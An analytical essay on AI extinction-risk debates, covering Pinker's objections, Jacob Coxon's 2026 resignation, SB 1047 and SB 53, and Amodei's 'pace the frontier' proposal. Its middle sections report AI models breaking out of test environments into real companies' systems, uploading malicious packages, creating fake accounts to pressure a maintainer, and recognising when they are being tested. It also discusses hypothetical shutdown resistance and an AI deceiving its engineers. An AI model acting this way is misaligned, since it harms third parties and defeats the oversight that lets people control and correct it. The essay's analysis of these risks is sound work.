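Pinker calls doomer scenarios preposterous, and his first example is an AI that is told to make paperclips and uses human bodies as raw material. In *Enlightenment Now*, he argued that such stories are self-contradictory because the AI has to be brilliant enough to take over the world but stupid enough to misunderstand a simple request, and the designers brilliant enough to build it have to foolishly put it in charge without testing it.

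Pinker has turned out to be largely right about misunderstood instructions. Language models are good at working out what people mean, and few would take an order for paperclips literally. The version of the paperclip story that depends on such a misunderstanding is probably no longer worth relying on.

But understanding what someone wants is different from wanting it too. People know that sex evolved for reproduction, and they use contraception anyway. An AI could likewise understand its developers' intentions in detail and still pursue whatever its training happened to reinforce. This is closer to Alexander's view, as Robbins describes it, that a machine can have goals beyond those its builders intended. The contradiction Pinker points out doesn't arise in this version, because the AI understands what people meant.

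His remark about designers is harder to dismiss, since companies do test their models before release. The disagreement is about whether those tests will still catch most problems as models get better at recognising when they are being tested.

### Chips and electricity

According to Robbins, Pinker also argues that AI's reliance on humans for chips and electricity is a kind of insurance. Alexander replies that people will hand power over to AI.

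An AI that killed everyone today would soon lose its electricity, and nobody would be left to repair its computers. So killing everyone would make no sense for an AI until robots could run power stations, mines and chip factories by themselves. This is a useful test of the timing in extinction stories, and "AI 2027" passes it. In the passage Pinker quotes, the AI covers prairies and icecaps with factories and solar panels before it attacks.

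AI's dependence on people would protect them only while it lasted, and companies have strong commercial reasons to automate factories and power stations. It also does little to prevent a catastrophe in which humans survive but lose control. An AI that needed engineers could pay them, deceive them, or make itself so useful that switching it off would ruin the economy. People already run many computer systems that would be very expensive to turn off.

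### Probabilities as moods

In Robbins's account, Pinker dismisses estimates like Alexander's as "moods with decimal points". The phrase is a bit unfair to Alexander, who gives a wide range and no decimals. It would better describe the superforecasters' estimate of a 0.38% chance of extinction.

Pinker's complaint is serious, though, because nobody can check such estimates against a record of past extinctions. He notes that Alexander's figures make extinction more likely than Marco Rubio winning the 2028 Republican presidential nomination. Pinker means the comparison to sound absurd, but it also shows two checks that Alexander's estimate lacks. Pinker took Rubio's odds from a prediction market, where traders lose money if they are wrong, and the outcome will be known within two years.

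A bet on the end of the world is hard to design. The economist Bryan Caplan and Eliezer Yudkowsky made one in 2017. Caplan paid Yudkowsky $100 up front, and Yudkowsky agreed to pay back $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI had not ended the world by 1 January 2030. Interest aside, Yudkowsky should accept if he thinks the chance of doom by then is above 50%. But someone who expected no catastrophe could accept the same terms as a 13-year loan at about 5.5% a year above inflation. So the bet is weaker evidence about the risk than it seems, and its outcome won't show whether AI will end the world after 2030.

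Alexander's estimate can still be useful without a long record of similar events, because he uses a probability to express how strongly he believes something. Other people can use it to judge how much evidence it would take to change his mind and how large a sacrifice he should be willing to make. Stating a number also makes inconsistencies easier to catch, such as when someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at one in four saves for retirement as though it were zero.

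Alexander's estimate is also not unusual among people who work on AI. *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) cites Katja Grace's 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, more than half of whom put the chance of extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment at 10% or more. Their agreement could reflect a shared mood, so the survey is a reason to examine the arguments but a poor substitute for them.

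Pinker's argument is strongest if he means that nobody should treat 25% as a measurement. A policy that makes sense at 25% but not at 15% depends on a distinction that no one can really draw. But many policies, including testing powerful models before release, would make sense at 25%, 15% or 3%.

### Whether doomerism backfires

The subheading of Pinker's letter says that AI's dangers are real but that "doomerism may be counterproductive". He argued at greater length in *Enlightenment Now* that false alarms about catastrophe can themselves be catastrophic. In the late 1950s, American fears of a "missile gap" with the Soviet Union helped drive the nuclear arms race, although the United States was ahead. In 2003 the American government justified invading Iraq by citing the possibility that Saddam Hussein was developing nuclear weapons. Pinker also worried that people who think humanity is finished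 may see no point in trying to save it.

Warnings about AI may have sped up its development, much as fears of a missile gap fed the nuclear arms race. In February 2023 Sam Altman wrote that Yudkowsky had probably done more than anyone to speed up the arrival of AGI. He said Yudkowsky had interested many people in the subject, helped DeepMind get funding and been critical to the decision to start OpenAI. Altman had some motive to say this, but his account is plausible. People who believe that a technology will decide the fate of the world may well want to build it before someone worse does. Altman's account is probably the best evidence that warnings about AI have backfired.

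There is less evidence of fatalism. According to Fortune, more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter in July 2026 asking the US government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" AI development, which suggests they had not given up.

Dated predictions carry a different risk. If 2027 passes without anything like the events of "AI 2027", many people will remember the title and forget that the authors' median dates were later. Pinker's remark about six weeks suggests how easily this could happen. It would also hurt the credibility of people such as Joseph Carlsmith, who made no such prediction.

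A warning can backfire and still be correct. American physicists urged their government to build an atomic bomb partly because they feared Germany would build one first. Germany was nowhere near succeeding, but nuclear weapons were as dangerous as the physicists thought. Pinker's argument is therefore about how and when to warn people. It can't show that the danger is small, and it would be strongest if he had already shown that by other means.

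### Common ground and possible tests

According to Robbins, both men think AI is dangerous and want governments to regulate it but not ban it. Pinker's safeguards include liability and payment for harm, along with a state-backed body through which the industry regulates itself. Alexander wants limits on computing power. But Robbins also reports that Alexander sees only two acceptable futures, one in which alignment research succeeds and one with a permanent ban on minds smarter than humans. So the two men's agreement about bans probably covers today's AI but not superintelligence.

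They also disagree about whether AI can suffer. Alexander has cited a "pain vector", a pattern inside a model that is associated with pain, and compared people who dismiss it to the surgeons who once operated on babies without anaesthetic. Pinker calls concern for machine suffering "depraved". Robbins's fictional Rand thinks the vector is only a record of words. No test that both sides would accept seems close. But the answer has little bearing on the risk of catastrophe, because an AI could take control without feeling anything.

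Experiments could do more than arguments to settle the dispute about drives. Researchers could tell a model that it will be shut down, and vary whether it still has a task to finish. If it resists only while the task is unfinished, it is behaving like Russell's robot. If it also resists afterwards, LeCun's first answer is wrong, and the model has something closer to a survival instinct. If clear instructions stop the resistance in both cases, and continue to do so as models become more capable and tasks get longer, Pinker and LeCun will have a much stronger case than the argument about evolution gives them.

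The test would have to include situations with no sign that anyone is watching the model, and these are getting harder to arrange. Even so, the result would be a verifiable prediction of the kind Pinker said he would rather bet on.

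## Jacob Coxon's resignation and the replies to it

On the evening of 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic and gave his reasons in seven posts on X. He had spent three years on pretraining, the stage at which a model learns from vast quantities of data, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives".

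Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) reports that the posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, but X counts views, so the number of people was probably smaller. By 13 September the first post had 169 million views. In *I Agree With Jacob* (2026), the technology blogger paddo compares this with about 6 million for Jan Leike, who left OpenAI in May 2024 with a similar warning, and attributes the difference to people still at the labs who publicly said that Coxon was right. Their support probably helped, but the Wall Street Journal had also published an exclusive 18 minutes before the first post, and AI models had been breaking into other companies' computers all summer, so it is hard to say what made the difference.

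### What an insider can testify to

In some posts, Coxon said he expected "superhuman systems that can hack anything" soon, and thought that avoiding disaster might take a temporary ban on making models more capable. In others, about his colleagues, he wrote that people who build AI sincerely think it might kill everyone before the end of the decade, and that senior staff who admit to fear in private choose calmer words for the press.

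Gary Marcus, who thinks talk of extinction has done harm, still found this second kind of claim credible. He argued that three years at the two companies qualified Coxon to say what people there commonly think, though presumably not all of them think it. He saw much less reason to trust AI researchers about how the world works outside their technical field. That distinction seems right, because Coxon can establish that many people at the labs are afraid but not that their fears are justified.

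Coxon reported little first-hand evidence of safety failures. He told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep up with competitors. He worried that a company under pressure to race would later have to "cut corners". Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, makes a similar point. Coxon called the companies' safety work inadequate for the pressure it was under, but he never called it fake.

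Coxon's most useful observation was probably that models detect when someone is testing them, which he said was now "just a daily fact" of working with them. Outsiders can check that claim, and it matters more than his opinion about extinction because it makes good test results less reassuring.

Critics attacked Coxon's credentials, noting that he had been at Anthropic for only four months and worked on model capabilities rather than safety. Marcus said some of the attacks were false and called it absurd to describe someone with more than two years on a technical team at OpenAI as an entry-level employee.

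The AI researcher Ben Goertzel raised a more serious objection in *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook* (2026). He alleges that Coxon already held these views before he joined either company, and that an organised network helped him publicise them. Most people had thought Coxon was a programmer who saw something alarming at work. If Goertzel is right, the resignation is weak evidence about what Coxon saw there, since he might have given the same warning anyway. This would not affect what Coxon said about his colleagues, because several of them confirmed it.

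But their agreement has a similar weakness. Anthropic presents itself as the safety-minded company, so it probably attracts people who already think AI is dangerous. Its worried employees therefore can't each be counted as independent evidence of the danger.

Coxon's financial choices are some evidence that he meant what he said, though he could still be wrong. He left Anthropic two months before any of his shares there would have vested, and he kept his OpenAI shares, which would probably lose value under a temporary ban on better models.

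### Hubinger's figure

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied early the next day that "Jacob is correct here" and that he personally put the chance that AI kills all humans at ">10% within the next decade". He believed Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence and was "not clearly on track" to solve the problem. He also described the risk from current models as "low", according to The Korea Times' *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026).

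News reports soon merged the two men's statements. Chen (2026), in *10% Chance AI Kills Us by 2030, Warns Jacob Coxon*, combined Hubinger's percentage with Coxon's date and attributed the result to Coxon, who had given no percentage. A summary box in The Korea Times attributed the figure to Anthropic, although the article below it correctly presented it as Hubinger's own estimate.

Hubinger's decade ends in September 2036, more than five years after Coxon's, which ends at the end of 2030. If the yearly risk stayed constant, a 10% chance over Hubinger's decade would mean about a 4.4% chance by the end of 2030. But Hubinger thinks current models pose little risk, so he presumably expects most of the danger later. If the risk doubled every year and totaled 10% over the decade, the chance by the end of 2030 would be only about 0.2%.

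Gold (2026), in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, objects to putting a percentage on the risk. He argues that most people who hear "10%" from Anthropic's head of alignment science will take it for an expert estimate, even though nobody has observed an extinction caused by AI and no field has a record of predicting one. This is a fair complaint about how the number sounds, but it applies equally to anyone who says 0%.

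Other insiders were more careful about numbers. Samuel Marks, a safety researcher at Anthropic writing in a personal capacity, said that AI developers thought extinction or something similarly bad could happen in the next few years. He added that more senior employees were generally more concerned. He said they carry on partly for commercial reasons and partly because they believe less responsible developers would otherwise get there first.

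Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, told CNN on 13 September, "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him". Both men think AI is dangerous, but Coxon had raised the possibility of a temporary ban, whereas Amodei had just published an essay in favour of "pacing" AI development, which he said did not mean halting training. In February, Anthropic had dropped a pledge to stop developing its models if it could not control their risks, arguing that if it paused alone, less cautious rivals would dominate the industry.

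### The break-ins of summer 2026

In July, OpenAI and Anthropic announced about a week apart that their models had got out of test environments and into real computer systems.

The OpenAI case involved Hugging Face, a company that runs an online library of AI models. Jerry Kaplan, who teaches at Stanford and earned one of the first doctorates in AI in 1979, described the case in Persuasion's *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence*. To test how well a model could hack, OpenAI turned off the safeguards that normally prevent hacking and told the model to "pursue advanced exploitation using complex attack paths". The model reasoned that Hugging Face's collection of security programs might help, so it used flaws in both companies' systems to break into Hugging Face and cheat on the test. Hugging Face noticed the intrusion, and both companies fixed the flaws.

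Anthropic disclosed four incidents between 30 July and 9 September. Its report, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), traces them partly to a misconfiguration, which had connected the models to the internet although Anthropic had told them they were in a simulation. One model uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic also judged the models' behaviour misaligned, because they discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no sign that they had tried to hide what they did.

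Meta and Google later confirmed that their models had also entered real companies' systems during tests. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, citing Axios, reported that by late September OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were examining tens of thousands of episodes in which models had behaved unexpectedly. These episodes include much more than break-ins, and many may be trivial.

### Rehearsals or engineering failures

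Marks cites the break-ins as evidence that developers cannot program an AI to behave as they would like. The models hacked their way into real companies "even though no one asked them to do this", he wrote. On this reading, the incidents were early examples of how people could lose control of AI. A model pursuing a goal met an obstacle and got around it in a way its developers had not expected. A more capable model might do the same and cause damage that people could not repair.

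Kaplan thinks the same events show the opposite. In October he told Lehmann that fears of AI rising up to wipe out humanity were "complete and absolute nonsense", and he called the public debate a "clown show". In the Hugging Face case, he points out, the model had every chance to pursue its own aims once it was free, but it finished the job and reported its results. He believes that computers have only the goals people give them and that even a superintelligent AI would wait for instructions, and he calls any other behavior a bug.

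The two men describe the same facts differently. Kaplan is right that OpenAI asked its model to break into things, and Marks is right that it did not ask the model to break into Hugging Face. Kaplan also concedes more than he may intend with the word "bug." He defines it as a failure to carry out people's intentions faithfully, which is close to what safety researchers mean by misalignment. They worry about what such a failure could do in a very capable system, whether or not anyone calls it a goal.

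An engineering failure can still be a disaster, as Chernobyl was. The Irish Times' *AI apes fiction as OpenAI and Anthropic models go rogue* (2026) also describes an engineering failure, but says the frightening part is that the designers had not allowed for the capability of their own creations.

Ken Archer, who works on responsible AI at Microsoft, and Nobel Suhendra, a student at Oxford, offer another explanation for the break-ins. Archer (2026), in *The AIs Are Not Going Rogue*, describes language models as "plot extenders", which continue a story from what came before but cannot assess whether it still makes sense. On this view, a truly general intelligence would notice that an instruction had become absurd and question it, so the break-ins show the limits of AI's intelligence, and the idea of an all-powerful AI that follows orders mindlessly contradicts itself.

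This plausibly describes a model that keeps attacking despite mounting signs that its target is real, but it is less convincing as an argument against catastrophe. Clever people sometimes pursue a bad plan for years without questioning it, and they can be very effective while they do. A system could likewise be good at hacking without the kind of reflection Archer has in mind.

If the models attacked only because they believed they were in a simulation, telling them the target is real should stop them. The UK AI Security Institute tested something close to this after an incident of its own. In a July test with internet access on and cyber safeguards off, an Anthropic model submitted malicious code to a real software project and made fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026) reports that when the institute replayed the scenario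 and told the model that the target was a real, unrelated person, the rate of attacks did not fall. When asked separately, the model often said that attacking would be harmful.

That result counts against the view that the models were simply confused about where they were. It also supports the earlier suspicion that a model that can describe good conduct may not act on it. Newer Claude models attacked less often in the replay, which is encouraging, but they also said more often that they were being tested, so the improvement is harder to interpret.

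Kaplan is right that none of this is evidence that a model wanted power. But the incidents do bear on Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor's claim that controlling AI without solving alignment is not especially hard. The operators were among the most experienced AI companies in the world, and they had turned safeguards off or connected a test to the internet by mistake. A defender of the claim could reply that nobody had really tried to control the models, but if these companies make such mistakes, a hospital or a bank probably will too.

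According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), the company paused the training of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited internet access, and now trains them without any live connection. If the engineering reading is right and the trouble lay in the test environments, break-ins of this kind should become rare. Products that need the internet to be useful can't be fixed this way. Marcus (2026), in *We must recall open-ended AI agents with internet access from the market*, wants companies to withdraw those products until they can repair them, like cars with defective brakes.

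### A 0% chance

Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, and Marcus both disputed the prospect of extinction by 2030. Their claims cover a shorter period than Hubinger's:

| Who | Claim | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Coxon | People building AI believe it could kill everyone | by the end of the decade |
| Hubinger | Over 10% chance that AI kills all humans | the next decade |
| Huang | 0% chance of the end of the world | 2030 |
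| Marcus | AI will not kill all humans | by 2030 |

Huang gave his figure to CBS, according to Hong (2026) in *'They must be doing it for ulterior reasons'*. He called predictions of catastrophe by 2030 "irresponsible" and said they had no basis in science. Three days later, in an interview with Ezra Klein, he said the same about Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of 10–20%. Hinton would partly agree, since he had told CNN in August that such figures were a "wild guess", according to Scribner (2026) in *Enough predictions*.

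If Huang meant exactly zero, he would need to show that catastrophe by 2030 is impossible. Neither a few past cases nor the absence of any could show that. Zero is also a strange choice because Bayes' rule updates a probability by multiplying it, so no evidence could ever raise it, not even an AI seizing every power station in the country.

He probably meant that the chance is too small to worry about, and if so, he has a reasonable case. Four years is a short time to build an unstoppable system that could kill everyone. Anything below 0.5% rounds to zero, including the superforecasters' estimate of 0.38% for the whole period to 2100 and the 0.2% by 2030 that would follow from Hubinger's own estimate if the risk doubled each year. So the two men could nearly agree about 2030 and still disagree completely about 2036.

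Rounding can hide a risk worth reducing, though. In the earlier calculation of the deaths that a year's delay might cause, the break-even risk was 1 in 2,700, which also rounds to 0%.

Huang told Klein that the doomers' track record was "literally horrible". That is true of many predictions of disaster, but not of predictions about AI's abilities. In the 2022 tournament, the experts gave higher estimates of extinction than the superforecasters and also predicted AI's abilities more accurately. Huang also said that frightening talk could put young people off college, because they would expect AI to take the jobs. That may well happen, but it is more an objection to warnings about employment than to warnings about extinction.

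His most interesting argument was that if the labs insist they cannot control their products, "we have to shut the labs down" (Ruberry, 2026, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang dismisses AI fears as 'distraction'*). He seems to have meant this as a challenge, assuming that people who believed their own warnings would stop. Coxon and Marks had already given the usual answer, that each company expects a worse one to take its place if it stops. That explains why the companies keep going, but it does not make it safe to continue.

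Taken literally, Huang's condition goes further than Amodei's proposal. Hubinger had said two weeks earlier that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning a superintelligence, which under Huang's condition seems like a reason to forbid the company from building one.

### Not by 2030

After Coxon told the CNN presenter Anderson Cooper that the human species might not be here in five years, Marcus wrote a reply advising Cooper not to worry about that scenario. Marcus does not think machines are trying to take over, or will be any time soon, and says today's AI is not superintelligent.

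Both points are good reasons to doubt extinction by 2030, but they get weaker as the date gets later. Marcus presumes that superintelligence will arrive eventually but gives no date. Someone could accept everything he says about the next four years and still put the risk over ten years at 10%.

His objection that nobody has explained how every last human would die does not depend on the date. He adds that people who predict extinction know very little about how war works. He considers *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the best attempt so far, but still calls its account of the extinction itself weak. This objection does answer Hubinger, whose 10% refers to the death of all humans. Hubinger could reply that a person can expect to lose at chess to a much stronger player without being able to say how. But the rules of chess guarantee that somebody can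 win, while there may be no way for an AI to kill eight billion people who are scattered across the world and fighting back.

Marcus did not conclude that AI was safe. A week after the resignation, the BBC interviewed Marcus after playing clips of Huang, Sam Altman and Senator Bernie Sanders. Huang had said everything would be fine, and Sanders had said AI was more dangerous than nuclear weapons. In *Sam Altman says trust me*, Marcus (2026) found none of the three credible. By October he was warning that "every minute we wait risks disaster". This sounds much like the people he criticises, but he was talking about faulty products already on sale.

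### Existing law

President Donald Trump rejected new rules for AI and said that criminal and civil law could already deal with any problems. He wrote in a post that his government would not "in any way hinder or stifle" the industry's growth. Ma (2026) reported the post on 19 September in *Trump vows to create an 'AI Force' and nods to justice system*. Trump also promised an "AI Force", modelled on the Space Force, and an AI "czar", but gave no names or dates.

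The break-ins are a useful test of his claim about the law. Hacking was already illegal, and a company in Hugging Face's position can sue for its losses. Civil law suits such cases fairly well, because the damage is limited, the victim survives and the defendant can pay. Criminal law fits less well, since it usually depends on what a person intended, and nobody at the AI companies seems to have intended a break-in. These laws did not stop several companies from having similar incidents within a few months. A few expensive lawsuits might make them more careful, but an extinction would leave nobody to sue, which is also a problem with Vitalik Buterin's proposal for liability.

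The United States has no federal law that specifically regulates AI models, according to The Korea Times. Relying on existing law therefore mostly means waiting until someone has been harmed. That is sensible for many new products, but whether it is sensible for AI depends on how likely the first serious harm is to be irreparable, a possibility Trump had already dismissed as a hoax.

Trump's claim about growth could be right even if the danger is real. He expects AI to be bigger than the Industrial Revolution and wants to keep America's lead over China. Someone who accepted Hubinger's 10% could still oppose a slowdown by arguing that China would not join in. But they would have to weigh the danger from AI against the risk of falling behind China, and Trump's argument leaves out the danger from AI.

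Huang defends existing law more carefully. He accepts that safety concerns are legitimate and wants AI companies to assign more engineers to safety and verification. He would hold the companies to existing laws before lawmakers write new ones. He also suspects that they are really asking to be "relieved of the laws we do have". He does not say which laws in the remarks Hong quotes, but he may have meant competition law, which rival companies might break by agreeing to slow down. If so, this is a real difficulty with a voluntary slowdown, though a government could remove it by ordering the slowdown itself.

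By October, Coxon was proposing that New York City adopt its own rules for the most advanced AI, according to IBTimes UK's *Former Anthropic Researcher Warns AI Could Escape Human Control* (2026). A city can do little about what companies build elsewhere, but the president had just turned down the idea of new national rules.

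## California's SB 1047 and the question of motive

Jensen Huang, like many people, suspects that AI companies have "ulterior reasons" for warning about AI. Some critics think the warnings are advertising, since a program that could wipe out humanity sounds capable enough to handle ordinary business tasks. Others think the companies want strict rules because large firms can afford to follow them and small rivals can't.

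Marc Andreessen made the second charge in his June 2023 essay, borrowing an idea from the economist Bruce Yandle. In the 1980s Yandle noticed that laws against selling alcohol on Sundays had two groups of supporters. Baptists wanted the laws for moral reasons, and bootleggers wanted them because they could sell illegal alcohol while the shops were shut. In Andreessen's version, the Baptists are sincere believers in AI risk, and the bootleggers are company heads who would profit if the government approved a few large suppliers and shut out start-ups and open-source software. He expects the bootleggers to get what they want because they are more cynical than the Baptists.

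He had some reason for suspicion. Three weeks before the essay came out, Sam Altman had suggested to a US Senate committee that a new agency should license the most powerful AI models.

The theory can be true even if most people who worry about AI are sincere. It predicts that large AI companies will support proposed safety rules they can easily afford. California's SB 1047 was a test of that prediction in 2024.

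### What the bill required

Scott Wiener, a state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. The final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), covered a model only if training it took more than 10²⁶ calculations and cost more than $100 million. It also covered a new version of such a model if someone spent more than $10 million on adapting it. The developer of a covered model would have had to:

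- protect it against theft and be able to shut down every copy under the developer's control
- publish a safety plan and follow it
- test the model before release, and hold it back if it posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm"
- hire an independent auditor every year from 2026
- report safety incidents to the state's attorney general within 72 hours

The bill's definition of "critical harm" included mass casualties from chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, and cyberattacks on infrastructure that caused at least $500 million in damage. It also included harm on that scale caused by an AI acting with little human oversight, if the same act by a person would be a serious crime. This last category is fairly close to what people who fear losing control of AI have in mind.

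If a violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, a court could fine the developer up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used in training, and up to 30% for later violations. For the cheapest covered model, those maximums would be $10 million and $30 million.

The thresholds exempted nearly every start-up and university. A small company could spend $9 million adapting a covered model that someone else had released without taking on any of the developer's duties. This fits poorly with Andreessen's theory, because the bill would have imposed costs on the largest companies and not on their smaller rivals.

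Small companies still had some grounds for concern. If following the rules cost $5 million, that would be 5% of the cost of a $100 million model but only 0.5% of a $1 billion one, so the expense would be a greater burden for a start-up that grew past the threshold than for Google. Many start-ups also built on models that Meta gave away, and Meta might have become less willing to release them if it were held responsible for what other people did with them.

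### Who supported it

The table compares each company's position with what the theory predicts.

| Who | Prediction | Position on SB 1047 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Support | Opposed it |
| Google | Support | Raised concerns |
| Meta | Support as a large firm, though it also released open models | Raised concerns |
| Anthropic | Support | Asked for changes, then leaned in favour |
| xAI | Support | Its owner, Elon Musk, said California should probably pass it |
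| Andreessen Horowitz | Oppose | Opposed it |

OpenAI (2024) argued in a letter to Wiener that national security was a matter for the federal government, and that the bill could drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of California. Wiener replied that the letter "doesn't criticise a single provision of the bill", as reported in Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024). He was nearly right, because although OpenAI mentioned the safety plans and a new state board, it objected to California running them rather than to what they would require. OpenAI said it wanted federal rules instead, but Congress has still not passed any for AI models, so in practice OpenAI's position meant having no binding rules.

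Meta told Wiener that the bill threatened to make California unfavourable to AI development, according to a Reuters report in ThePrint. Andreessen Horowitz campaigned against the bill as a threat to start-ups and open-source software. Andrew Ng argued that lawmakers should regulate harmful uses of AI rather than the general technology. The Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li warned in Fortune that the bill would hurt academics and small developers, partly because people would hesitate to build on a model that its maker might have to switch off. The final text partly addressed Li's concern, because the shutdown rule covered only copies that the developer controlled.

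Anthropic had offered to support the bill if legislators changed it, and legislators accepted many of its amendments. Anthropic (2024) then told Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's "benefits likely outweigh its costs", but added that it was not certain. That is lukewarm support from a company that supposedly stood to gain valuable protection from its rivals. Anthropic did shape the bill to suit itself, but mainly by asking for less enforcement before any harm had occurred, a change that would have helped every company the bill covered.

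SB 1047's warmest support came from people without AI companies to protect. In a *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell* (2024), the four professors called the bill "the bare minimum for effective regulation". Yandle's Baptists and bootleggers want the same law, but most of the AI companies cast as bootleggers in California tried to stop or weaken the bill that the Baptists wanted.

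A simpler theory, that companies resist rules that cost them money, better explains why OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill. It doesn't explain why Musk supported it, since his company would have had to follow the rules too. Andreessen could reply that big companies were holding out for a federal licensing system, which would protect them from rivals much better. The professors noted that SB 1047 didn't include a licensing system. So the episode counts against the idea that large companies welcome any expensive rule, but it doesn't show that they would oppose one they had designed.

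### The veto and the law that followed

The bill passed the Assembly by 48 votes to 16 and the Senate by 30 to 9, according to the encyclopedia entry *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*. Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024.

In his veto message, Newsom (2024) objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, which could give the public "a false sense of security" because smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous. He also complained that it did not account for whether a system was used in a risky setting. But he agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, and he explicitly disagreed with people who saw no problem to solve.

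Newsom's stated reasons give little support to skeptics who celebrated the veto. He did not call the danger overblown, and extending the bill to small models would have burdened start-ups. He may also have had other reasons. He began his veto message by noting that California is home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies, and a governor has an interest in keeping them there.

The same day, Newsom announced that experts would help the state work out a better approach, as reported in the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024). Li was one of them. Exactly a year later, Newsom signed SB 53, another bill by Wiener. It requires developers of the largest models to publish information about those models, report serious safety incidents to the state and protect whistleblowers. Companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue must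 also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks.

SB 53 has no compulsory audits, no shutdown requirement and no ban on releasing an unreasonably dangerous model. Its maximum fine is $1 million per violation, whereas SB 1047 would have allowed a fine of up to $100 million for a first violation involving a model that cost $1 billion in computing power.

Anthropic endorsed SB 53. In a long reply to a critic, reproduced in Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026), Dario Amodei says the company argued for a stronger version than the one that passed. This is Amodei's account of his own company's conduct, and the law probably placed little extra burden on Anthropic because the company already published a safety plan.

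### "Pace the frontier"

On 12 September 2026, four days after Jacob Coxon resigned, Amodei asked the whole industry to slow down. His reasons, given in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), were that AI had begun to speed up its own development and that the Hugging Face break-in could have been far worse. He worried that within 6–12 months a more capable group of agents could take over the entire internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

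Amodei proposed that every leading company let outside evaluators work inside it with the same kind of access as employees. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the speed of progress, and their governments would seek a similar agreement with authoritarian governments. Anthropic immediately committed to bringing in the evaluators. Amodei thinks a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, because the models available then were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about controlling dangerous ones.

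The blogger Rod Trent thought the timing was suspicious. Trent (2026) writes in *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee* that "frontier" is a word that "sounds like statesmanship and functions like a moat". His suspicion has some basis, since Anthropic was ahead of OpenAI and preparing to sell shares to the public, and if everyone slows down together, the leader stays in front. Amodei writes that a coordinated slowdown would let companies do safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". But companies would be unlikely to agree to a slowdown that did sacrifice it, so an honest proposal would probably contain the same promise. Altman and Musk, who had the most to lose from freezing Anthropic's lead, both responded favourably.

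Karpf (2026) makes a more careful criticism in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* He believes Amodei is sincere but not worried enough to delay the share sale, and says all of Amodei's proposals happen to benefit Anthropic. He also doubts that the evaluators would stay independent, because Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000, and an evaluator working beside its staff for a fifth of that will eventually apply for one. He compares the arrangement to Enron's with Arthur Andersen, the accountants who were supposed to check its books.

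He wants more government oversight, with real fines. Noah (2026), in *There’s a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, also wants regulation but doesn't want Anthropic and OpenAI to design it. Andreessen uses a similar suspicion of the companies to argue for fewer rules.

### The leaked bill

The best evidence of self-interest appeared in October, when Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. Hashim (2026) describes its main provisions in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*. The bill would have required outside evaluations but set no standards for the evaluators. The government would have had to persuade a federal court to block a dangerous model, and the court would have considered the harm to the developer. The bill would also have overridden state laws on frontier AI, including SB 53.

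Hashim edits a publication that takes catastrophic risk seriously, so he judged the bill by a demanding standard. He still credits it with good provisions on security and on AI that escapes its test environment. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group that co-sponsored SB 1047, said the draft made him "viscerally angry". Anthropic soon promised changes, Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*. In a statement quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, Anthropic's head of federal affairs said the draft turned older proposals into legal language and left out newer ideas such as pacing.

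Anthropic was trying to shape the rules in its own favour, but it wasn't building a barrier against small rivals. A bill that makes it hard to block any model also protects Anthropic's competitors. Arguing for such a bill would be strange if the company's warnings were a scheme to bring in strict regulation, and it looks more like the work of a company that fears both AI and regulators.

Amodei returned to the subject on 30 November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). He wants legislation to include risk assessments, audits, embedded evaluators and speed limits on AI that improves itself, but he still considers a pause infeasible and undesirable. Eli Lifland, who co-wrote "AI 2027", considers these proposals too weak. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026), he calls for pausing AI research as soon as possible and then negotiating with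 China.

### Who pays for the publicity

Both sides spend money on politics. eNCA reported in September that Andreessen and his allies "lavishly fund" political committees that support politicians of both parties who favour AI growth, and that Anthropic is leading an effort to match them. Leading the Future, the best-known committee on Andreessen's side, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million from backers including his firm and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who want AI safeguards.

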